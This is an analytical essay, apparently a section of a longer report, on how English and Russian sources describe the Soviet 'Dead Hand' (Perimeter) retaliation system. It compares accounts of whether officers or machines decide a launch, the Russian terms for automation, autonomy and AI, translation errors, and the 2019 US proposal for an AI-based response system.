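Yarynich told Hoffman that it was "utter stupidity" to keep the Dead Hand secret, because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it. *Dr. Strangelove* makes the same point about its doomsday machine, so writers had a good reason to mention the film. Those who did tended to describe the Dead Hand as fully automatic, like the machine in the film.

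### The American debate of 2019

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), used the Soviet system as a precedent for a proposed American one in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons might leave a president too little time to respond, at most six minutes in some cases. They suggested "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The president would approve a set of responses in advance. The system would then detect an attack, choose among those responses and direct the launch.

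They wrote, citing Hoffman's book, that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once the Soviet leadership had given the order, and launched the remaining missiles. Their description includes no human act after that order, so it leaves out the three officers who, by Hoffman's account, would have had to make a decision. The quoted phrase might be fair for the last part of the sequence, after a crew has launched the command rockets. They also cited an interview in which General Yesin described Perimeter as improved and functioning, but this is not evidence about who would launch.

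Lowther and McGiffin called Perimeter an automated "dead man" switch and said their own system would be far more than that, because it would determine the response itself. If Perimeter needs a crew, their proposal was an even bigger step than they acknowledged, since it would have removed the officers whom Soviet planners apparently insisted on keeping. Danilevich, Surikov and Hoffman all reported that the Soviets had considered a launch system without people and rejected it, so the Soviet precedent counts against the American proposal more than for it.

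Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, missed this argument in his reply, *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019). He argued that the new Russian weapons had not really changed the strategic balance. He also warned that in a war, damaged sensors and false data would confuse a computer at least as badly as they would confuse people. He thought artificial intelligence should help people decide but never decide for them. He used "Dead Hand" in his subtitle without describing the Soviet system. In discussing the American proposal, he clearly swapped one English word for another, writing "autonomous" where Lowther and McGiffin had written "automated".

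Motherboard, a technology news site, described Dead Hand as a Russian "fail-deadly", meaning a fail-safe in which everyone dies. In his 1993 article, Blair had used "fail deadly" for the message with which the General Staff switched the system on. A term he had applied to an action by officers had come to describe the whole machine.

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives the most careful short description of Perimeter in this debate. Field called the system "semiautomated" and wrote that three officers deep in a bunker "were to launch" the command rockets. This description keeps people in the process, but "were to launch" sounds more like an instruction than a choice, whereas Hoffman had said that the officers would have to decide.

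Field then quoted Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, who had written in 2014 that the Soviet high command was "just that crazy". According to Field, Nichols based this judgement largely on the danger of taking humans out of the loop. Field didn't point out that this hardly fits a system in which three officers launch the rockets. Hoffman had used the word "crazy" to make the opposite point, that the Soviets had thought the fully automatic design was crazy. A reader commented below Field's article that Perimeter was meant to transfer launch authority to local commanders, "not to launch an attack automatically".

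Five years later, in War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin described their earlier proposal as an "artificial intelligence-enabled" system that would "partially address" the problem of a president's ability to respond in time. This is milder than "automated strategic response system", but their title, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, still used the Soviet system's nickname.

### The encyclopedia version and the quarrel of 2025

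An online encyclopedia article on Dead Hand says near the top that accounts differ on whether the system launches by itself once leaders have activated it, and that newer sources suggest a human approval process. But a few paragraphs later, citing a 2017 post on a motoring website, it describes the design as "mostly automatic" and able to decide on a retaliatory strike "with no (or minimal) human involvement".

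The remark about newer sources is also misleading. Danilevich and Surikov said in 1992 and 1993 that the Soviets had rejected an automatic trigger, and Yarynich's reply to Blair followed within months of the original article. The account in which people take part in the launch is therefore about as old as the fully automatic one. Writers have not moved steadily from one account to the other, since Blair used "semi-automatic" in 2003 and "automated retaliation" in 2014.

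Dead Hand returned to the news in the summer of 2025, when Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, mentioned it in a social media post during a quarrel with Donald Trump. On 1 August Trump wrote that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to be repositioned in response. The BBC's headline referred to Medvedev's "comments", the Guardian's to a "menacing tweet" and Al Arabiya's to Russia's "nuclear strike capabilities". None of the three headlines described an automatic machine, but this is weak evidence that journalists had become more careful, because the story was about the two politicians and the submarines. The nickname can also mislead without the word "automatic", because "Dead Hand" suggests a mechanism that acts for the dead rather than living officers in a bunker.

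### Eleven descriptions compared

The table sorts eleven descriptions of the Soviet system by what happens after leaders switch it on. In an "automatic" description, the writer mentions no further human action. In a "semi-automatic" one, someone takes a further action, and in a "human-decided" one, someone decides whether to launch. Many of these writers drew on one another or on the same few sources, so the totals are not a guide to the press as a whole.

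| Description | Wording | People after switch-on | Class | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair, 1993 | "launched automatically" | A small team with "mechanical procedures" | Automatic or semi-automatic, depending on when the team acts | Possibly two designs treated as one |
| Cornwell, 1993 | Sensors "automatically activate" rockets | None | Automatic | Dropped qualification |
| Coker, quoted in Slate, 2007 | A computer like Dr. Strangelove's | None | Automatic | Two designs treated as one |
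| Rosenbaum in Slate, 2007, following Blair | "semi-automatic" | One person pushes the button | Semi-automatic | Dropped qualification: no mention of switching on |
| Smith, 2009 | "At its heart was a computer" | None | Automatic | Two designs treated as one |
| Thompson in *Wired*, 2009 | "Doomsday Machine" in the title | A crew with launch authority | Human-decided | Headline stronger than text |
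| WRVO, 2009 | "automatic retaliatory system" | None | Automatic | Introduction stronger than interview |
| Hoffman in West Hawaii Today, 2012 | "partially automatic" | Duty officers decide | Human-decided | None |
| Blair, 2014 | "automated retaliation" | None | Automatic | Dropped qualification |
| Lowther and McGiffin, 2019 | "ultrafast and automated" | None | Automatic | Dropped qualification |
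| Field, 2019 | "semiautomated" | Three officers launch | Semi-automatic | Leaves open whether they may refuse |

By this test, six of the eleven descriptions clearly present Perimeter as automatic, but only Cornwell wrote that no person could intervene. The other five don't mention a crew. Omitting the crew makes the mistake hard to correct, because Perimeter does have computers, and parts of it are ultrafast and automated. An editor could check such a description phrase by phrase, find most of the phrases defensible, and still print an article that gives the impression that a machine can start a nuclear war by itself.

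## What changes when the words are "artificial intelligence" and "autonomous"?

The American debate of 2019 introduced two more terms, "artificial intelligence" (AI) and "autonomous", neither of which specifies who decides on a launch. "Artificial intelligence" describes the methods by which a machine reaches its results. "Autonomous" means that a machine can work without something, which in Russian may be an operator or only a supply of fuel. Engineers could use seismometers and relays to build a device that launches missiles without people or AI, and officers could still make every decision in a command post that uses AI throughout.

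### Automation and *intellektualizatsiya*

Russian has a separate word for adding AI to a system, *intellektualizatsiya*, or "intellectualisation". Automation, *avtomatizatsiya*, is the older process, and its products include Soviet command systems and remotely controlled weapons. Suppose an automated command system plots incoming missiles with fixed formulas. If its engineers add a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to tell warheads from decoys, they have "intellectualised" it. The officers may keep the same screens and authority.

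Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, warns that people in Russia and abroad often confuse automation, autonomy and AI. She lists *intellektualizatsiya*, "robotisation" and "digitalisation" as other terms for automation in Russian military literature. If the literature does use *intellektualizatsiya* that loosely, a sentence about "intellectualising" command could refer to machine learning or just to new computers. For the contrast between the terms, she refers readers to work by Anya Fink.

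Fink also co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), a long survey by CNA, an American research organisation, for the Pentagon's AI centre. The survey found no official Russian definition of *intellektualizatsiya* but gives two descriptions. In a Russian military journal in 2020, it meant the widespread use of AI that can perform "creative functions" normally left to people. A description from 2008 refers to "intelligent" systems that human experts create and store in databases in advance. Such systems need written expertise but no learning, so an engineer in 2008 could have "intellectualised" a command system with software that a writer in 2020 might have considered ordinary. In July 2022 Russia adopted a concept for weapons that use AI, which may define the term, but the document appears to be classified.

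The Russian Defence Ministry's military dictionary describes AI as a foundation for building automated control systems, and its list of AI's uses includes creating and issuing commands automatically. AI can therefore be part of an automated system and run one of its automatic steps, rather than being a higher stage that replaces automation.

English-language research on military AI defines "automated" differently from the Soviet definition. Nadibaidze adopts a definition in which an automated system follows a preprogrammed script for a task and doesn't need a person to take part. A household thermostat, which is automatic under the Soviet standard, would therefore be automated under this one. She uses "autonomy" to mean that a machine performs tasks people would ordinarily do, without detailed rules, which makes it less predictable. A specialist who learned the words this way could read a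 correct translation, "automated combat command and control system", and picture a script that runs by itself.

### The meanings of *avtonomnyy*

*Avtonomnyy* is the usual Russian word for "autonomous", but it also means "self-governing", "self-contained" and "stand-alone". It can describe a republic within Russia or the heating of a house that isn't connected to the district boiler. The related noun, *avtonomnost'*, is the ordinary term for a vessel's endurance, the time it can spend at sea without taking on supplies. A command bunker with its own generators, air and water would be *avtonomnyy* even if it were full of officers. "Autonomous command bunker" would be a literal translation, but many English readers would imagine a bunker run by computers with nobody inside.

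The appendix to the CNA survey seems to contain a mistake of this kind. It lists Russian systems with the "AI/autonomy aspect" of each, and the entry for Shadow, a craft designed in St Petersburg to operate on and below the surface, begins "Increased autonomy (up to 6 months)". A figure in months almost certainly measures endurance. The entry on the next page for Marker, an experimental ground robot, links to a Russian announcement that it had crossed 30 kilometres of rough ground "in autonomous mode", which in that case means that it drove itself.

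Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, is autonomous in both senses. It has no crew, and its small reactor gives it "unlimited distance", a phrase Edmonds and colleagues quote. They consider it at least semi-autonomous but could not tell how much machine learning it contains, if any. They doubt it needs much, because finding a path across open ocean is fairly simple unless the vehicle stays very close to the sea floor.

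As of 2021, official Russian definitions didn't resolve the ambiguity. Edmonds and colleagues found no clear Russian classification of autonomous systems and no rigorous distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous ones. The Russian military encyclopedia defines a robotic system as one that can act "both autonomously and with an operator in the control loop". Under this definition, autonomy is a mode that the same machine can switch into and out of.

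The American definition is stricter. A 2012 Pentagon directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The words "once activated" address the thermostat problem, because switching the machine on doesn't count as intervention. By this test, the sensor-triggered system that Korobushin described would be autonomous, but the one that Yarynich described would not, because a crew has to act after it is switched on. The directive doesn't fit either system perfectly, since planners would presumably have chosen the missiles' targets long before.

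Russian generals sometimes use "autonomous" for a machine that still takes instructions. Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's military academy, wrote in 2021 about moving from "robot control" to "setting tasks for the robot". Agaev and colleagues define control as automated even if a person only sets the goals, so a robot that receives a task and works out the rest could be both autonomous and automated in Russian. In English, autonomy usually ranks above automation, so a reader may think a system has to be one or the other.

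### The Rocket Forces' definition

According to Stefanovich, the online encyclopedia of the Strategic Rocket Forces defines AI in military affairs as a field of research whose models, systems and devices "imitate human intellectual activity", specifically perception and logical inference. The main areas of research are knowledge-based systems, neural systems and heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to find a good answer without trying every possibility.

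The entry also names three uses in the Rocket Forces:

- decision support, in which software helps officers to assess a situation or plan;
- intelligent weapons, mainly missile guidance;
- expert systems, which apply the recorded knowledge of specialists.

An expert system has a store of knowledge, often in the form of if-then rules, and a program that applies them to the facts of a case. In a missile regiment, one rule might be that if the pressure in a component has fallen while its temperature has stayed normal, a seal has probably failed. Another might be that a failed seal means the missile needs inspection within a day. The program links the two rules, recommends the inspection and can display the reasoning behind it. The program does not learn from data, and a technician could work through every step by hand. It still counts as AI under the Rocket Forces' definition, which explicitly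 includes software that draws conclusions from stored knowledge and explains how it solved a problem.

Stefanovich writes that "elements of AI" already support management decisions about Russia's strategic nuclear forces. Under this definition, the phrase could mean a neural network that compares satellite images or a few hundred rules about repairs. His published examples are modest. Russian specialists proposed an automated system for supplying mobile missile units in 2015, and in 2018 others described a neural network, tested on air-conditioning equipment, that predicts how much longer missile components will last.

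Guidance is also separate from the decision to launch. Edmonds and colleagues list five new Russian weapons that can carry nuclear warheads, and give "guidance" as the AI or autonomy aspect of each. The Sarmat missile is on the list largely because it can carry Avangard, a glide vehicle that manoeuvres on its way to the target. Avangard's chief designer, Herbert Efremov, says that the vehicle calculates its path before launch and that nobody, including the Russians who launch it, knows which path it has chosen. That leaves a striking amount to a machine, but it does not affect who orders the launch.

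### Perimeter as an AI

Perimeter might count as AI under the Rocket Forces' general definition, because its sensors perceive in a sense and the chain of conditions Yarynich described leads to a logical conclusion. It fits the encyclopedia's description of an expert system less well. An expert system accumulates knowledge, derives new knowledge from it and explains its answers, whereas Yarynich describes Perimeter as comparing readings with conditions that people set in advance.

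About a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the technology site Engadget published a book extract by Imbrie and Buchanan under the headline *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*. Engadget presumably wrote the headline. In the text, Perimeter follows "a series of if-then commands", but "a lowly bunker officer" decides whether to launch. The headline therefore attributes to an AI the task that the text gives to an officer. It also suggests modern technology, because most readers in 2022 would have associated AI with programs that learn.

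The headline had some basis in the text, where Imbrie and Buchanan refer to "the expert systems in SAGE and the Dead Hand". SAGE was an American network from the 1950s that combined radar data to help direct interceptors against Soviet bombers. "Expert system" is a poor label for it, because SAGE was working before researchers built the first expert systems. Its full name, Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, is more useful, since a Soviet engineer would probably have called the same arrangement "automated".

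The extract also compares automated nuclear retaliation to playing chicken in a car "without brakes or a steering wheel". That comparison would fit a system triggered by sensors alone, but an officer who can refuse to launch is a brake, though perhaps an unreliable one. The extract also repeats the popular version of the Petrov story, in which "everything" was in his hands. Readers come away thinking that people controlled the warning and a machine controlled the launch, which is nearly the reverse of what the better evidence suggests.

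Ryabikhin repeats a more specific claim, which he attributes to "some unconfirmed information", that the central component of Perimeter's "program and command complex" is based on AI software. He adds only that the complex monitors the situation with its own sensors, which simple rule-based software could do. If the claim is about the Soviet system, the software was most likely rule-based, given the technology of the time. If it is about a later upgrade, "AI" could mean almost anything. Either way, the claim wouldn't show that the crew had gone, because software that interprets the sensor data could report its conclusion to the same officers in the bunker.

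Edmonds and colleagues describe Perimeter more carefully, though in a section on AI, autonomy and nuclear weapons that begins by asserting that AI and autonomy played a significant role in Soviet nuclear forces during the Cold War. They call Perimeter "automated", then "not fully automatic", and then "semi-automatic", and they explain that a human command unit would compare the authority delegated to it with the sensor data. In the next sentence they contrast semi-automatic systems with "fully automated" ones, so the word they first used for Perimeter now describes systems unlike it. The passage is still clear because it mentions the human unit, but a writer who borrowed only the adjectives and the section's heading could easily produce another account of Perimeter as an autonomous doomsday machine.

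### Counting Russia's AI systems

Shadow appears in an appendix titled "Russian systems incorporating AI or autonomy", which has well over a hundred entries. Edmonds and colleagues explain that a system needed only a mention of AI or autonomous activity in the reporting to be included, and that many reports merely asserted that a system had "AI components". The title is therefore stronger than the test for inclusion. Including too much made sense for mapping a field of research and industry, but the total, which counts a sea mine called Surface twice, would be a bad measure of how many Russian weapons use AI.

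| Entry | AI or autonomy aspect in the appendix | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Msta-SM and Koalitsiya-SV artillery | "Targeting automation" | Automation, by an unstated method |
| Orlan-10 drone | "Tactical ISR" (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) | What the drone is for |
| Shadow | "Increased autonomy (up to 6 months)" | Probably endurance |
| Humanoid robot for deep water | "Tele-operated" | A person operates it from a distance |
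| Rosatom research project | "Quantum computing" | A different technology |
| The armed forces' automated control system (ASU) | AI for managing battlefield information | AI inside an automated system |
| Kalashnikov combat module | A neural network that identifies targets and makes decisions | AI in the current everyday sense, if the claim is true |

Some weapons, such as the POM-3 landmine, are hard to classify. A sensor in the ground picks up footsteps, and an algorithm reportedly distinguishes a soldier's from a civilian's before the mine fires its warhead into the air. Edmonds and colleagues point out that mines which recognise a target by its signature are not new, and that the AI in this one isn't obvious. But the mine operates without a person once it is in place, so it is automatic in the Russian sense and probably autonomous in the Pentagon's, whether or not it contains any AI.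 A list of AI weapons that excluded it on technical grounds would omit a weapon that selects and kills people without human involvement.

The appendix's entries for command and early warning do not include Kazbek or Perimeter. The closest entries are the national defence command centre in Moscow, the ASU and an unnamed upgrade to the missile-warning system. Russian reports on that upgrade in February 2021 said that AI would help radars measure and assess threats, but no part of the system would "think" on its own.

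Three Russian officers, Galkin, Polyandra and Stepanov, made a similar distinction that year in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal. According to Edmonds and colleagues' summary, they argued that Russia should use AI to analyse a changing military situation and leave the final decision on nuclear weapons to the appropriate people. The officers were less careful about the United States. They cited Lowther and McGiffin's proposal when discussing American views, and wrote that most studies suggested AI could launch a nuclear strike if it saw an advantage. They didn't mention that the head of the Pentagon's AI centre, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, had publicly rejected the proposal's reasoning in September 2019, a month after it appeared.

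## How much of the misreading is due to translation?

Mistranslation explains some Western errors about the ordinary Russian command chain, but few about Perimeter. One test is whether an error would remain if every word had been translated correctly. In 2015 Interfax wrote of an "automatic combat management system". Changing "automatic" to "automated" would have removed most of the problem, because nothing else in the report suggested that a machine made the launch decision. Cornwell's claim that no human could reverse a sensor's mistake would have remained, because he was writing in English about an article in English.

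The compiler of FAS's *Sourcebook on the Okno* (2014), a collection of documents about Russian space surveillance sites, warns that several of the documents translate *kontrol'* as "control". The correct word is "monitoring", because the sites watch satellites and don't steer them. Correcting the translation is enough to remove this misreading.

### Dictionaries that swap the pair

Translators who look up the two adjectives can easily find the wrong one. In Multitran, a user-compiled dictionary, the entries containing "automatic control system" use both Russian adjectives. An entry for gas distribution gives *avtomatizirovannaya sistema upravleniya* ("automated control system"). In another entry, a contributor expanded ASUTP, the Russian abbreviation for an industrial process control system, with *avtomaticheskaya* ("automatic").

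The abbreviations are also ambiguous. Both adjectives begin with the same letter, so the A in ASU or ASBU could stand for either. The Soviet standard specifies which one is meant in ASU, but a translator who sees only the abbreviation and doesn't know the standard has to guess. The dictionary gives two Russian versions of "automatic control system diagram", one with *avtomaticheskaya* written out and one with just ASU. Interfax's translator may have expanded an abbreviation wrongly, though there is no direct evidence of this.

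The same thing happens with "automated". A Multitran page of terms filed under weapons of mass destruction translates "automated process control system" with *avtomatizirovannaya*, but "automated technological process control system" with *avtomaticheskaya*. Adding "technological" doesn't justify the change. The first entry is correct, but its example sentence describes a "fully automated" system that needs "minimal operator intervention", so even here the English plays down the operator's role. Multitran also gives *avtomatizirovannyy* as a technical equivalent of "automatically controlled".

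These entries show that the mistake is easy to make, but not how often translators make it. They also suggest why it tends to exaggerate the machine's role. Most official names of Russian command systems contain "automated", so even a translator who confuses the two words at random will mostly err by writing "automatic" in these names. The opposite error is possible only where the Russian text has *avtomaticheskiy*, which few of the names contain.

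Machine translation did not cause the misreading in at least one case. Michael Peck, an American defence writer, used a Google translation of an interview that General Yesin gave to the Russian newspaper *Zvezda*. In the passage quoted in The National Interest's *Meet "Dead Hand"*, Yesin says that "when it works" Russia will be able to launch only the missiles that survive the first attack. The Russian verb was probably *srabotaet*, "goes off" or "is triggered", so "when it works" is clumsy and makes the system sound unreliable, but it doesn't make it sound automatic. That idea appears in Peck's own words, in a reposted version of the article. *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* describes a system that would launch missiles "without the need for a human to push the button".

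### What Russian media call Perimeter

Translation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the misreading. In a small sample of eight items from Russian news sites and magazines, the accounts of Perimeter were no more accurate than English ones. Six of the eight followed a September 2026 investigation by the Danish media group Danwatch, which reported that Russia had modernised Perimeter's command post in the Urals.

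The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta covered the investigation in Yesina's *Rossiya modernizirovala sistemu otvetnogo yadernogo udara "Perimetr"* (2026), and the history magazine Rodina covered it in Tsygankova's *RF modernizirovala sovetskiy yadernyy kontur "Perimetr"* (2026). Vesti's *Ekspert Khodarenok obyasnil* (2026), on the state television site, is an interview with a military commentator, Colonel Mikhail Khodaryonok. A minor portal, Komandir, published Sokolov's *Dva kilometra pod zemlyoy* ("Two kilometres underground", 2026). The tabloid site Life.ru published *Avtomatika Sudnogo dnya* (roughly "Doomsday automatics", 2026), and parliament's newspaper published Kozin's *Udar vozmezdiya* ("Retaliatory strike", 2026).

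The two earlier items are an explainer on the Dead Hand from the business news site RBC, *Chto takoe sistema "Mertvaya ruka"* (2026), and Life.ru's *"Perimetr" v stroyu* ("Perimeter in service"), which probably dates from November 2020. For each item, the table gives the first phrase, excluding the headline, that describes what kind of system Perimeter is.

| Item | First description of Perimeter | Adjective | Who or what launches |
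|---|---|---|---|
| Life.ru, probably 2020 | A secret automatic system for delivering a nuclear strike | *avtomaticheskaya* | The system, but officers can stop it by answering its call |
| RBC, January 2026 | An automated system of guaranteed retaliatory nuclear strike | *avtomatizirovannaya* | The software "itself", if nobody answers |
| Yesina, 27 September 2026 | A system of automatic retaliatory nuclear strike | *avtomaticheskiy*, describing the strike | Software based on AI |
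| Tsygankova, 28 September 2026 | A system of Soviet nuclear strike | Neither | Not stated in the introduction |
| Vesti, 28 September 2026 | A system for controlling the retaliatory nuclear strike | Neither | "The system" |
| Sokolov, 29 September 2026 | A Soviet system of guaranteed retaliatory strike | Neither | In the headline, an order that doesn't need the living |
| Life.ru, 1 October 2026 | A Soviet system of retaliatory nuclear strike | Neither, though the headline has the noun *avtomatika* | The system, if nobody answers |
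| Kozin, October 2026 | A Russian system of nuclear deterrence | Neither | Retells both a self-launching version and one with a crew |

Two of the eight items use "automatic", one uses "automated" and five use neither. The sample is too small to give proportions for the Russian press, and its items are not independent. Two come from Life.ru. Rossiyskaya Gazeta and Rodina share a publisher, and most of the writers were reacting to the same news. But a reader can clearly infer very little from the adjective about the claim that follows it.

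RBC is the best example because it uses the correct word, *avtomatizirovannaya*, for Perimeter, but says in the next sentence that the system is meant to launch missiles "automatically". It later says that all the processes are automated as far as possible, "which excludes the influence of the human factor". Under the Soviet standard, automating a process leaves people in the system, but RBC treats it as a way to remove them. Russian journalists evidently use the word as loosely as English ones do.

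Even an accurate English translation of Yesina's account would be alarming, because she describes a more autonomous system than most Western writers do. In her account, an "autonomous control system", a complex AI program, decides to launch the command rockets. It analyses data from early-warning radars and from seismic, radiation and pressure sensors, and may conclude that a nuclear strike has hit Russia and act without an order from the Defence Ministry.

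Yesina gives no source for the AI claim, and she names one of the system's developers as "Vladimir Yarynin", apparently meaning Valery Yarynich, whose own account of the system included a crew. A foreign reader might still reasonably treat a government newspaper as an official source and take the claim as confirmation.

Some of the Russian claims first appeared in English. RBC traces the first report of the Dead Hand to the New York Times in 1993, and repeats a line about the automatic launch of thousands of warheads that Blair wrote in an opinion article there. Kozin translates the same passage, then retells Yarynich's interview with *Wired*, calling the magazine "Weird" and dating the interview to 2006 instead of 2009. An American writer who quoted these newspapers as Russian evidence would partly be quoting the American press.

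Some Russians with military backgrounds also describe an automatic launch. Anatoly Matviychuk, a retired colonel, told Life.ru that if people stop responding, the system "automatically" takes a decision and a strike follows. Alexei Leonkov, a military commentator, said the system would automatically order the launch of all ballistic missiles at preset coordinates. Both are less authoritative than Korobushin, whose account of a launch without anyone pressing a button is the strongest objection to the translation theory.

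The Russian versions still give people a role. RBC, citing the news agency RIA Novosti, describes Perimeter as querying the General Staff when it detects signs of an attack. If the General Staff calls off the retaliation, the system goes back to monitoring. If nobody answers, it tries Kazbek, and the software decides only after that. In this version people can stop a launch but don't have to approve one, whereas in Yarynich's the rockets stay in their silos until a crew acts.

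Yesina and RBC also describe a timer. Leaders switch Perimeter on when they receive a warning, and it acts after a set time unless somebody turns it off. It would therefore launch if the leaders survived but did nothing, whereas the version Yarynich describes would shut itself down as long as its link to the General Staff held. A reader could not tell which account is true from the word "automated" or "automatic".

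### Secrecy, deterrence and a good story

Better translation would not overcome Russia's secrecy about its nuclear command system. TASS's *Diplomat describes Russia's nuclear arms control system as effective and secure* (2018) reports the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as saying that the system's names, codes and algorithms are not a subject of discussion even at a high level. The headline is also poorly translated, because "nuclear arms control system" sounds like a treaty when it means the command of nuclear weapons. According to the subheading, the system can respond "automatically" if Russia comes under attack. A translator could easily correct the headline, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the claim about automatic response.

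According to Yesina, Danwatch reporters used procurement records to trace large deliveries of building materials to "Object 1335" in the Urals between 2018 and 2024. Outsiders can learn from records like these that a bunker has grown, but not what orders the people inside it have. However, secrecy doesn't explain why so many writers assume a machine where they lack information, since they could just as easily imagine a crew that wasn't there.

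Deterrence gives Russians a reason to emphasise Perimeter's automation over its human crew. Khodaryonok told Vesti that an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by paralysing the leadership, and that Perimeter exists to prevent this. The argument is stronger if the launch does not depend on people in a bunker who might hesitate. Korobushin had the same incentive when he spoke to the Americans in 1992.

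Vagueness can also help in making a threat. According to RBC, when Dmitry Medvedev brought up the "dead hand" in his 2025 quarrel with Trump, he referred to it as something that might not literally exist. This let him hint at a doomsday machine without claiming that Russia had one. But it is hard to show that officials cultivate the ambiguity as a policy. Routine secrecy would look much the same from outside, and the commander of the rocket forces had a good opportunity to exaggerate in 2011 but described Perimeter mainly as a way of getting orders to launchers.

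Writers in both languages also favour dramatic stories. ABC News opened its 2009 report with "the stuff of science fiction" and a device that triggers a nuclear holocaust. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* drew on a Gizmodo post about the *Wired* article about Yarynich, and no step involved translation. On the Russian side, Sokolov's headline puts the secret two kilometres underground, while Life.ru's earlier article gives a depth of 250 metres. In an October 2026 headline, Life.ru claimed that the Dead Hand has a neural network that will send NATO back to the Stone Age.

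A more exact English vocabulary might reduce the misreading, but the usual candidate, "human in the loop", is itself inexact. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026), a Georgetown law journal article, that the phrase is no longer useful. In ordinary use, a person "in" the loop takes part directly, a person "on" it supervises, and a person "off" it is absent. DiNapoli objects that the category depends on where somebody draws the loop.

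His example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver's role depends on how the process is defined, even though the car and the driver's behaviour stay the same. The driver is in the loop if the process includes switching the device on and steering, but on the loop, watching, if it covers only speed and distance.

Perimeter raises the same problem for the loop that the household thermostat raised for the Russian terms, although DiNapoli is writing about how the Pentagon chooses and attacks targets. Even Korobushin's version has a human in the loop if the loop starts when an official switches the system on. DiNapoli also complains that the phrase leaves out people who shaped the process earlier and sets no minimum for what the person in the loop contributes. Without a minimum, a bunker crew with orders to launch on a signal would still count as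 "in the loop".

The table applies the same test to each cause.

| Cause | Example | Would the error survive a correct translation? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped adjective | Interfax's "automatic combat management system" | Mostly no |
| Conflicting testimony | Korobushin's launch without a button | Yes |
| Loose Russian journalism | RBC's "automated" system that excludes people | Yes |
| Secrecy | Ryabkov's undisclosed algorithms | Yes, because nobody can check the claim |
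| Deterrence | Khodaryonok on inevitable retaliation | Yes, because the exaggeration is in the Russian |
| Dramatic storytelling | Peck's system that needs no human | Yes |
| Inexact English terms | "Human in the loop" | Yes, and a correct translation may use them |

Translation is probably the main cause of errors about Kazbek and the rocket forces' ASBU, where the Russian wording is dry and fairly clear. For Perimeter, translation matters much less than conflicting testimony and dramatic retelling. None of the eleven English descriptions of Perimeter compared earlier visibly depends on a mistranslated adjective, although an interview behind them could contain one.

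### How to read a Russian statement

Since correct translation removes only some of the errors, a reader of a Russian claim about nuclear automation has to check more than the adjective. Five steps catch most of the problems:

1. Find the original adjective and the noun it describes. An abbreviation isn't enough, and a strike may be "automatic" when the system is "automated".
2. Identify the stage the words refer to: warning, decision, order or launch.
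3. Ask what a person can start, stop or change after the process has begun. A person who can cancel a launch has a different role from one who must approve it.
4. Check whether the text describes a design, a test or a system in service.
5. Date the source, then date whatever it relies on.

The opening sentences of RBC's explanation make a useful trial, because they contain both words. The table goes through their main phrases in order.

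| Russian | Loose English | Careful English |
|---|---|---|
| *rossiyskaya avtomatizirovannaya sistema* | Russia's automatic system | a Russian automated system |
| *garantirovannogo otvetnogo yadernogo udara* | that guarantees nuclear revenge | of guaranteed retaliatory nuclear strike |
| *prednaznachena dlya togo, chtoby* | it will | it is intended to |
| *avtomaticheski zapustit' ... yadernye rakety* | fire nuclear missiles by itself | automatically launch nuclear missiles |
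| *esli vse zhivye komandnye punkty okazhutsya vyvedeny iz stroya* | once everyone in command is dead | if all living command posts are put out of action |

The careful version corrects the first adjective but has to keep "automatically", because RBC used the word. It describes the launch stage, and by itself could refer to a missile that responds to a radio signal with no crew present, whoever sent the signal. RBC says only later that the software also makes the decision. *Zhivye*, "living", is ambiguous, since a living command post could be one with people in it or just one that still works. The loose version removes this ambiguity by saying that everyone is dead.

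The sentences mention nobody who could intervene. People who can stop the system appear only in later passages, about the query to the General Staff and the timer. *Prednaznachena*, "intended", describes a purpose, so the sentences are evidence about the system's design, not about how the equipment is set today. RBC published them in January 2026, but the sources it names for the system's workings are mainly earlier press reports, including New York Times coverage from 1993. A careful reader would conclude only that a Russian news site believes Perimeter launches by itself.

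General Karakaev's 2011 statement to the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* gives a different result. *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*, on the Romanian newspaper site Adevărul, quotes both his confirmation that the system exists and his explanation of what it does. Karakaev said that when an order can't get through to some of the launchers, it can reach them through Perimeter's missiles.

He used neither adjective in these remarks. He was the serving commander, describing a deployed system, and he explained only how the rockets carry an order past a broken link once somebody or something has issued it. That explanation would be true whether the system relied on a crew in the bunker or a sensor trigger, and even if the president were alive and had given the order himself.
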